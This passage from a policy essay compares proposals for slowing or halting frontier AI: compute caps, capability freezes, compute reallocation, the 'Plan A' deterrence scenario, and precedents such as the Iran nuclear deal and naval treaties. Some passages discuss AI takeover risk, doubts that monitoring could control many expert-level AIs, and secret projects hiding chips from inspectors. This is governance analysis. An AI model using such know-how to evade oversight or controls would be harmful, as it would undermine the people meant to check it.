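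A freeze on capabilities would deal with both. It is the first of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project. Companies would temporarily stop improving their strongest models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this would be to make them spend all their compute on serving customers.

That rule is stricter than MIRI's cap for the companies it covers, since they couldn't train even a small model or run experiments to find better methods. It would burden everyone else much less, because universities and small firms would be unaffected. A milder version could let companies train new models no better than the best existing ones. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so a company might exceed that limit by accident.

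The main weakness of an American freeze is that it binds only American companies. Lifland and colleagues think it would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to imitate and worse American algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that a slowdown in research wouldn't remove. These are good reasons to think the United States could tolerate a freeze of a year or so, but they don't show that it could prevent superintelligence for 20 years on its own.

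Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the government could act at once, as Lifland and colleagues believe it could. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions caps on AI capabilities, and estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed bills within days in an emergency. MIRI's agreement would also need new laws in every member state, so this objection doesn't favour a low cap.

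### Permission in return for evidence of safety

Governments could also allow runs above a threshold if the developer first showed that they were safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules tied to compute, starting with a required risk assessment before frontier training. Carlsmith calls such approval "green-lighting" and thinks it could work within one country. A company would submit its safety case to a neutral regulator, as aircraft makers do, and competitors would never see it.

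Judging safety cases is much harder between rival powers. To judge an American company's safety case, an international body might need to see how the company trains its models. American officials would assume that some of the body's staff worked for China and that the methods would leak. If either country also had a secret project, the leaks would speed it up, and the slowdown would end sooner. Governments could share their methods openly, but Carlsmith expects the leading country to resist giving away its advantage.

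In the fourth option of Lifland and colleagues, independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government sets a ceiling on that risk, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month". A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing a safer but much less efficient algorithm, which a plain compute limit would give it no reason to do. But the example ceiling is far too high for a long slowdown, because a constant risk of 1 percent a month adds up to 30 percent in three years. Lifland and colleagues also admit that such judgments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the scheme.

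Requiring permission for larger runs protects only as well as assessors can tell safe runs from dangerous ones. Evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe, so an honest assessor would have to refuse most requests, and a lenient one would let dangerous runs through. MIRI's cap leaves much less to the assessor's judgment. A permission rule also does nothing about better methods in runs below its threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models wouldn't have needed permission.

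Putting the threshold at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would largely fix the second problem. It would still be less restrictive than a cap at the same level if developers could get approval for ordinary models similar to ones with a good record. MIRI's draft already allows exemptions, so the difference would be how readily officials granted them.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Several proposals limit the research that leads to stronger models but not the size of any single training run. Under Lifland and colleagues' second option, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that each company published nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so that it couldn't keep any advance in capabilities to itself. They wouldn't have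 to decide what counts as safety research.

The third option limits automated research. Companies could use an AI for research and development only if its training had finished at least, say, nine months earlier. At the pace METR measured, a nine-month-old model could manage software tasks about a sixth as long as those the newest model could. Progress would slow, but companies would keep developing stronger models. A commenter worried that capabilities would build up unused, without real-world evidence on whether the models were aligned. The commenter also worried that it would be hard to say when a model's training had ended.

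Larsen and Dean's November proposal is simpler. Companies would record and classify what every chip was doing and publish the totals, which independent auditors would verify. The companies would then reduce the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

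The delay may be so short partly because the cap is a percentage. A company that started with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, like the one in their illustration, would have to cut that research to just under a quarter of its original compute to meet a 15 percent cap. If the company's total compute tripled every year, research would be back at its old level after about 16 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post from June 2026, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research, which would not loosen as the company bought more chips.

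The percentage cap also allows very large training runs. A company with 700,000 H100s, equivalent to the New Carlisle site, could use 15 percent of them to train one model. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine months.

Auditing is another difficulty. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method couldn't verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

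The looser rules save customers money but make inspection harder. MIRI's cap needs inspectors too, but their work is easier because any general training run of 10^26 FLOP is illegal unless it has an exemption. Under a reallocation rule, inspectors have to know what each computing job is for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs disclosures of how compute is used, since a company can otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

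*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study who should give up the compute. In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and safety research lowers the later risk of catastrophe. Taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Rules that also slow capabilities research reduce the probability by at most one more percentage point.

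If that were right, much of the safety benefit wouldn't require any delay. But the result assumes that compute produces safety knowledge at a known rate, and researchers who think alignment needs decades of human thought would reject that assumption. A remaining risk of 14 percent, let alone 51, is also much too high to count as preventing the catastrophe.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends the most ambitious alternative, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors would otherwise expect superintelligence in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

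*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal based on four principles. The deal would forbid a rapid intelligence explosion, require research done in frontier training centres to be published, let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, and make progress reversible if the deal failed.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to compute from MIRI's draft. It holds back software and lets hardware grow, so that AI improves mainly through larger training runs. Plan A prefers this partly because large models can reason in language that people can read, whereas more efficient ones might use internal codes that nobody understands. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't remove an algorithm from a rival's knowledge.

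The growth would be enormous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage that gives the United States a limit of five billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Running at 40 percent of full speed, those chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in half a second. The same passage allows 80 million robots, and in the scenario the government pays citizens a growing dividend from the resulting wealth. If the scenario is right about the economy, a low cap would mean giving up most of this growth, though even sympathetic readers find its growth forecasts optimistic.

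The danger of a looser limit is that an intelligence explosion could happen much faster if the deal breaks down, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forbidden algorithms would also be available, because companies are allowed to research them and must publish what they find.

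Plan A relies on mutual threats to prevent this. American data centres would be in places such as Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and would stop unless they regularly received a signal from China. China's would be in Canada, under American control. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's computers. Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, because the other side would destroy their own computers in return, and much of the economy by then with them. Even a few days of hesitation could be too long. The scheme fails if neither side is willing to strike, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because both sides want to avoid striking.

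A looser limit and a low cap differ less in how well they guard against secret projects. Scott Alexander, who worked on the Plan A scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments could find an estimated 98.5 percent of chips. The team estimates that a secret project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, according to a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the scenario. Such a project would have at most about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. A low cap wouldn't reduce the number of chips it had. But Plan A would give it access to every published method, while MIRI's research limits are meant to prevent new methods from being developed.

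Under Plan A, millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts would be at work by the later 2030s. Another commenter doubted that any amount of monitoring could keep them under control. A low cap mostly avoids this danger. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and the chance that they adopt it at 5 to 20 percent.

Davidson suggests freezing the world's supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could change course later by building more data centres, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they already had. The same reasoning supports starting with a low cap, which governments can also raise. The objection to Davidson's plan is that better software leaks, so relying on it creates knowledge nobody can take back.

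### Halting or controlled development

Supporters of a halt and supporters of controlled development agree on a great deal, including that the present race is very dangerous. They debated their differences on LessWrong, under MIRI's draft. A critic of the draft agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it certainly would. The critic's group had run war games of such regimes, and the regimes often broke down. The critic argued that if time is limited, researchers should use it well, and that they would get more done with smarter AI assistants, stronger models to experiment on and plenty of compute. Banning most AI research would therefore waste the time gained by the ban.

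Defenders of the draft replied that its international body could make exceptions. The body could provide a data centre for a very large safety experiment if independent experts confirmed that researchers needed it. One defender added that governments would need to take nearly all the same steps for either plan, and that a halt needs only two or three more at the end. The critic answered that once the body began approving development, it would be running Plan A.

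The defenders are right that both plans need the same early steps: a deal between Washington and Beijing, a register of chips, and inspectors in data centres. But the plans diverge before "the last steps", because Plan A lets the number of chips multiply by thousands while the other plan restricts it. After a few years of Plan A, a halt would mean shutting down much of the economy.

A deeper disagreement is whether an AI can be clever enough to do the hard parts of safety research and still be safe to use. The critic thought people could plausibly control AIs that are somewhat more capable than humans, at least in some fields. Supporters of a halt tend to think an AI able to do that work would already be too dangerous to trust. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, because the disagreement is about stronger systems.

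*Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* lists developments that could end a halt, such as elections, the death of a leader, shifts in power between countries, and cheaper ways to hide computing. The same developments could end Plan A, whose team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040 at around 50 percent. If a halt were equally fragile, with a 50 percent chance of surviving each decade, it would have a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5 percent chance of lasting 30.

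Those odds are bad for any plan that needs decades to work, including MIRI's and ControlAI's. They also make it important how dangerous the world would be when the agreement fails. After ten years of Plan A, people would know much more about controlling advanced AI, but they would also have thousands of times more compute, which could be used to build AI they couldn't control. After a halt, they would have learned less, but a new race would start from roughly where AI is today.

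Carlsmith gives a reason to hope that agreements are less fragile than this. Suppose the probability of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes ahead alone, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too, but if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk that your own people die. Cooperation is stable as long as each side expects it from the other and believes these estimates. A new president who thought the danger was 2 percent would have less reason to hold back.

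Even so, Carlsmith expects limits on compute to hold for at least a few years and perhaps somewhat longer, but is much less confident that they would last decades because algorithms are hard to police. Those first years would also be the most valuable for safety research. This favours plans that make good use of a short delay, and counts against a low cap if researchers can't get exemptions quickly.

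### Protection by route

| | Larger declared runs | Better methods | Secret projects | Race after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP with research limits | Stops them | Holds for years, depending on the research limits | No legal large runs to hide among; hidden chips remain | Fewer chips and older methods, but less safety research |
| Compute freeze at the largest run so far | Stops them | Hardly slows them | Legal runs provide cover | Methods have kept improving |
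| American freeze on capabilities | Stops them in the US | Stops them at the companies covered | Little effect, especially abroad | Close to today's position |
| Permission on evidence of safety | As good as the assessors | No effect below the threshold | Legal runs provide cover; secrets may leak | Depends on what assessors approved |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Slows them | Slows them, for about a year in all | Little effect outside audited companies | More chips; somewhat more safety research |
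| Plan A | Allows them under supervision | Governments can ban dangerous ones | Tracks chips but publishes methods | Far more compute, but much more safety research |

No looser limit matches a low cap on every route to superintelligence. An American freeze on capabilities comes closest to matching it for declared companies and is the quickest to start, but foreign rivals limit how long it can last.

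The proposals needn't compete, because some could lead to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) answered the next day that American companies should pause their AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that they are serious. Lifland wants the government then to try hard to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Lifland would have the companies resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

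## Can a narrow aim justify a wide restriction?

A government that adopted a cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid many training runs that nobody thinks are dangerous, in order to stop a few that might be. Laws often work this way. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, excludes some careful 15-year-olds and still allows some reckless adults to drive.

### Rules that forbid too much

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) uses the driving age to explain what a rule is. Lawmakers want responsible drivers, but they write the law in terms of age because age is easy to check. This generalisation is overinclusive where it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive where it permits harmful conduct. It is a rule only if officials follow it even in those cases. If a restaurant has a "no dogs" sign but its staff let in any dog that seems well behaved, the sign is only a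 rule of thumb.

A compute cap forbids some harmless models and permits some dangerous ones. For example, a cap of 10^24 FLOP forbids a harmless translation model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but permits a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a much better algorithm.

Officials could avoid such mistakes by judging each training run on its merits, but they would make mistakes of their own. Schauer argues that lawmakers should compare the mistakes a rule causes with those officials would make without it, considering how often each kind happens and how much harm it does.

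As an invented example, suppose developers want to carry out 300 runs a year above the cap, one of which would cause a catastrophe, and assessors would catch the dangerous run nine times in ten. The cap would block 299 harmless runs a year. Assessment would allow those runs but let through a catastrophe every ten years on average. The cap is better if a catastrophe would do more harm than about 3,000 harmless runs would do good, and human extinction surely would.

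That is a good argument for having a cap, but it works only if the dangerous run is among the 300. By itself, it isn't a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^26, because much larger runs have been harmless so far.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Kaplow (1992) separates two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is when to decide what the law requires. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance, whereas a court decides what a standard, such as "drive safely", requires after somebody has acted. Rules take more work to write, but people can more easily find out what a rule requires of them, so they are more likely to obey it. The second choice is how detailed to make the law, which Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, describes as how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour.

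Rules to prevent superintelligence need to be set before training, because a court that decided afterward whether the developer had been reckless would be too late if the run had already caused a catastrophe. But a rule set in advance can still be detailed. It could set one cap for general models and a higher one for models that only read X-rays or predict protein shapes, or allow larger runs on approved methods. Someone can therefore agree with MIRI's researchers about the need to act before training and still object that a single cap for nearly all AI is too crude.

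A detailed rule is harder to apply, because somebody has to classify each run and developers will describe their runs as whatever the law permits. MIRI's draft keeps the cap simple and leaves the detail to exemptions. Schauer observes that officials seem to claim less authority when they narrow a rule than when they widen it. For example, admitting a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign is a smaller step than using the sign to keep out bears and pigs. So an exemption for medical AI should be easier to accept than an official's decision to ban a run below the cap.

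Lawmakers could instead forbid only the harm itself, as the protocol on blinding laser weapons does by banning only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol as a precedent for banning a technology before it spreads, but note that its wording wouldn't stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. They fear that an accidental superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas an accident with a laser injures only the people nearby.

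### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada, Israel, the European Union and elsewhere use a standard test to decide whether a restriction goes too far. They ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim (suitability), whether a less restrictive measure would do as well (necessity), and whether its benefits outweigh the harm to people's rights and interests (balance). American courts use different tests, and no court is likely to review a treaty between great powers directly, but courts in many countries could review the national laws that put the treaty into effect. The test is also a useful way to organise the argument, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI invite it by concluding that their measures are "proportionate to the risks".

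Preventing human extinction is as legitimate an aim as any government could have, so caps of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP both pass the first step. Anthony Aguirre's plan could be slightly harder to defend at this step, because it would also prohibit AGI that obeyed its owners.

The 10^27 FLOP cap is most open to challenge on suitability. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a company could obey Aguirre's cap and still get steadily closer to superintelligence. Courts usually require only that a measure contribute to its aim, and the cap does, because it stops the largest runs. But on its own it would contribute little. Aguirre would rely on liability and licences for the rest, and a court would have to assess those separately.

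A cap of 10^24 FLOP contributes much more, but opponents could challenge it for what it leaves unrestricted. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court struck down a government order that had cut off one Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, from Britain's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. Applying the proportionality test, the court found that the government couldn't justify singling out one bank when other Iranian banks posed the same risk. Someone refused permission for a 2 × 10^24 FLOP run could similarly argue that far stronger models remain in use. The government could reasonably answer that nobody can recall open models, and that stopping new runs still prevents the next advance.

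The lower cap is easiest to challenge on necessity, which requires that no less restrictive measure would protect about as well. None of the looser plans matches a low cap on every route to superintelligence, so opponents would do better to propose the same treaty with a higher cap. A cap several times higher would be low enough if the limits on research worked perfectly. The government might well succeed in defending the lower cap, but it would need evidence that research would leak, that rivals would cheat or that algorithms would improve unusually fast before the treaty was in place.

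Courts give governments some latitude when the science is uncertain. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it might make human infections harder to treat. The manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that nobody had proved this. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002, but added that governments may not base such measures on a purely hypothetical risk. A ban on training runs far above the frontier would probably meet that standard, given how many experts fear them. But the government would have little evidence of risk to justify banning a new run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP that used familiar methods.

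Another less restrictive approach would use compute as evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat a large training run as one sign that the developer should have foreseen harm. This would encourage care without forbidding anything, but like any standard, it fails because courts could apply it only after the harm had occurred.

On balance, the cap of 10^27 does well because it would stop only a few very large runs, by companies that can improve their models in other ways. The cap of 10^24 would deprive the public of most future general models and require far more intrusive enforcement. Governments should weigh those drawbacks against only the extra risk that the lower cap removes, which nobody has estimated.

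Judges also view restrictions more favorably when they expire or when officials must justify them again. The MIRI agreement would have no expiry date. A conference would review it every three years, but would need American and Chinese consent to raise the cap, even if it found the cap too strict.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Treaties have often set limits below what states could already do. Scher and colleagues collect precedents for each article of their draft, and note that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work for AI. They discuss the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of enforcement, but it is also the closest precedent for a cap far below the dangerous level.

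Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons normally use about 90 percent. The Iran nuclear deal limited the country's enrichment to 3.67 percent for 15 years, less than a twentieth of the weapons level and well below the nearly 20 percent Iran had already reached. Iran wanted enrichment for civilian purposes, and the other parties accepted a civilian programme but not a bomb. MIRI's researchers seem to propose the same approach, a low cap with a wide margin, so that harmless activity can't quickly turn into the dangerous kind.

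The margin is smaller than it looks. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, which they calculate with a formula that physicists worked out in the 1940s:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

- P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed.
- p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

It takes about 193 units of work to turn natural uranium into one kilogram of uranium with 90 percent uranium-235, if the waste contains 0.3 percent. About 140 of those units go into reaching 3.67 percent. The early stages take the most effort because the plant has to process so much material. A country with plenty of 3.67 percent uranium has therefore done almost three-quarters of the work for a bomb.

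The negotiators knew this, so they also limited quantities. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of an old type. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work, and starting with Iran's permitted stock would have reduced this to about 4,500. Each centrifuge did a little under one unit a year, so Iran would have needed about a year to make enough for one bomb, the breakout time American officials said they wanted.

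Nobody can do this calculation for AI. Negotiators could work backwards from a bomb to a number of centrifuges because the physics of enrichment was known, and so was the danger point, since states had been building uranium bombs for 70 years. MIRI's researchers don't know how many FLOP a superintelligence would take, and better algorithms keep changing the number, whereas the work needed to enrich uranium stays the same. So the deal supports having a margin but doesn't show how wide to make one.

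The parallel also fails because the enrichment limit took little away from civilian use. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent can fuel a power station, and enriching it to 90 percent would not have given Iran cheaper electricity. With general AI, the capability that makes a model more dangerous often also makes it more useful, so a training cap of 10^24 FLOP takes away more of the benefit than the enrichment limit did.

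Iran's enrichment limits were also easier to verify than a training-compute cap would be. Inspectors could measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and could even learn from swabbed dust what a plant had produced. A finished model's weights don't show how much compute went into training it, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the total from records and monitoring.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, whereas MIRI's draft leaves existing models in place. The deal also restricted only one country, which got relief from sanctions in return. A global cap would bind every country, including those that have never trained a large model and have little to gain except safety. The deal set its limit well, but it depended on a political bargain that lasted less than three years after it took effect. The United States left in 2018, and within three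 years Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

### Nuclear tests and battleships

Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. In 1971 the United States had tested a weapon of nearly five megatons underground, over 30 times that limit. Like MIRI's draft, the treaty restricted new tests and left existing weapons alone.

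The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It was meant only to hinder the development of even larger warheads, not to keep tests below a yield that might set off a catastrophe. The treaty is therefore a precedent for setting a limit below past practice, but not for doing so because the danger point is unknown.

The history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty also shows that imprecise verification can cause disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union estimated the yields of each other's nuclear tests from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. Both sides accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. American officials still accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit in the 1980s, partly because they misjudged the rock under the Soviet test site. The treaty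 came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure yields. A compute cap would cause similar disputes if inspectors' estimates of training compute were off by a factor of two, and the disputes would be more serious if the agreement setting the cap permitted military action against violators.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for a higher cap. Its negotiators banned only what they could verify, and left underground tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, those tests were hard to detect. MIRI's researchers chose to give verifiability little weight. A commenter on MIRI's post argued for putting it first. If training a superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, the commenter reasoned, nobody could enforce a ban on it, so governments should make plans that don't depend on such a ban.

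The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is MIRI's best precedent for making states give up what they already have. It limited the size of battleships and the total tonnage of each fleet, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships that the treaty listed by name. The powers wanted to end an expensive race, and almost any limit would have done that if it restrained them equally, so they didn't have to keep it below some unknown danger point. Battleships were also too big to hide and took years to build.

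The competition then moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so the powers built many cruisers of exactly that size. A compute cap would similarly push developers towards better algorithms and data. MIRI's researchers anticipate this better than most, since their draft also restricts research. But closing such gaps tends to extend a cap to neighbouring activities, so a plan's restrictions grow steadily wider even when its aim is narrow.

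### What the public hears about the ban

Critics could also say that these plans are described inaccurately, because a campaign asks people to support a ban on superintelligence, but the ban also covers models that companies already sell. Training today's best models again from scratch would almost certainly take more than 10^24 FLOP, so it would be illegal under MIRI's draft.

The charge needs some qualification, because the cap forbids repeating an older model's training run but doesn't necessarily prevent developers from matching its capability. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train in January 2025. If algorithms have since improved threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model today with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be legal if inspectors approved the run. The cap does forbid training new models as strong as the best ones of 2026.

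Existing models needn't go out of date either. The draft allows post-training with up to 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion tokens of new text, or 3 percent of the amount it was originally trained on. If inspectors agreed, a company could use this to add several years of news and scientific papers.

Pollsters have mostly asked about superintelligence or the pace of AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Both organisations favour restrictions and chose the questions, but wording alone cannot explain such large margins.

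Neither question describes a low cap. Someone who opposes superintelligence might be happy to see a somewhat better medical assistant next year, and a cap of 10^24 could prevent that. Someone who wants AI to slow down might prefer a plan that slows it without stopping it. The answers about pace arguably support a low cap more than the answers about superintelligence do, because a low cap would affect the pace of AI immediately. To measure support for the cap itself, a pollster would have to ask whether governments should forbid anyone to train a new AI as good as today's best, and keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips under inspection, to make sure nobody builds a superintelligence. Support would probably be lower, since people usually like a policy less once they hear its drawbacks.

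MIRI's researchers can reply that they have hidden nothing. They give their numbers in the main text of the draft, with a chart that compares them to well-known models, and say that some models of the time would exceed the cap. In its post on the thresholds, MIRI says openly that they are far below the frontier. Aguirre states his figures just as plainly. It is also normal to describe a law by its aim, as a government does when it calls a speed limit a road-safety measure, and nobody thinks this misleads drivers.

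That answers the charge for the papers themselves, but it is less convincing for a campaign whose supporters never read them. Unlike a driver, who sees the speed limit on a sign, a person who signs a statement against superintelligence sees no compute limit, and a politician could later cite the signature in support of a cap that the signer would have rejected. ControlAI's campaign has this problem more than MIRI's paper does, because its main demands give no compute level. Campaigners could easily fix this by saying that, to prevent superintelligence, they would also stop companies from training new general models as good as the present ones.

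### How much intrusion each cap requires

The level of the cap largely determines how closely inspectors must watch. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the compute needed for a violation falls, because inspectors already watch every chip at monitored sites and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips fails first, because a small facility looks like any other building.

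By their account, satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Governments could therefore learn much of what they need to enforce Aguirre's cap from outside the facilities, but to enforce MIRI's they would need people inside and a way to find clusters far too small for satellites to detect.

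Public records don't show who owns all of the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a thousandth of those 3.4 million chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half days.

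They also compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals. The table includes the rows from that comparison that most clearly separate the three plans, and two that all three share.

| Measure | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Miotti and colleagues (ControlAI) | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches to shut chips down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | No |
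| Satellite and aerial surveillance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes | No |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | Yes | No | No |
| Interviews with researchers and monitoring of their jobs | Yes | No | No |

Under MIRI's draft, even a university with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to register them and admit inspectors, or move them to a shared data centre. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chips, and could destroy broken ones only under supervision. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. After an accusation, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, provided the United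 States and China both agree to each one.

Better algorithms would make this worse. Barnett suggests that if people learned to train dangerous models across many small sites, governments might enlist internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. This would go some way towards monitoring everybody's traffic, even if the governments only wanted to find training runs.

Some of the intrusion isn't specific to a low cap. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same system to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because in each case they must know what the large data centres are doing. That is right for large data centres, but a government that wanted only to slow the leading companies could ignore the university's three servers.

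### The fear of authoritarian use

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to control chips centrally, monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. International oversight, narrowly defined powers and transparency could make these new powers harder to abuse.

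The argument that the race to superintelligence could itself end in tyranny is a good reply to anyone who would let the race continue. But it compares a low cap with no limits, while many critics want a looser limit that would need fewer inspectors. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of MIRI's case, because a handful of people can rule through a superintelligence only if it does what they want, and MIRI's researchers expect that it wouldn't. They think the main danger of the race is extinction, so the argument about tyranny will mostly persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment.

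It also matters who holds these powers. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Information about a laboratory in Brazil or France would therefore reach two foreign intelligence services, one of which serves a one-party state. The draft voids contracts that would stop employees from reporting violations, and it requires member states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But these protections do little for a researcher who is wrongly suspected of belonging to a forbidden project.

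Schauer sees rules largely as a way of deciding who holds power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles an hour has much less discretion than one told to "ensure safe driving". For the same reason, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is harder to abuse than a ban on "dangerous AI", because an official can't easily pretend that a run of 10^23 exceeded it. Aguirre's licensing tiers and ControlAI's safety conditions leave more to an official's judgment, even though Aguirre's compute threshold is higher.

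MIRI's limits on research lack that protection, because officials would have to judge in advance which ideas to ban. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but concede that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI. Some of their precedents are not reassuring. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless officials release it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996. The government had a real security reason, since encryption helps enemies hide their messages, but the same mathematics now protects online banking.
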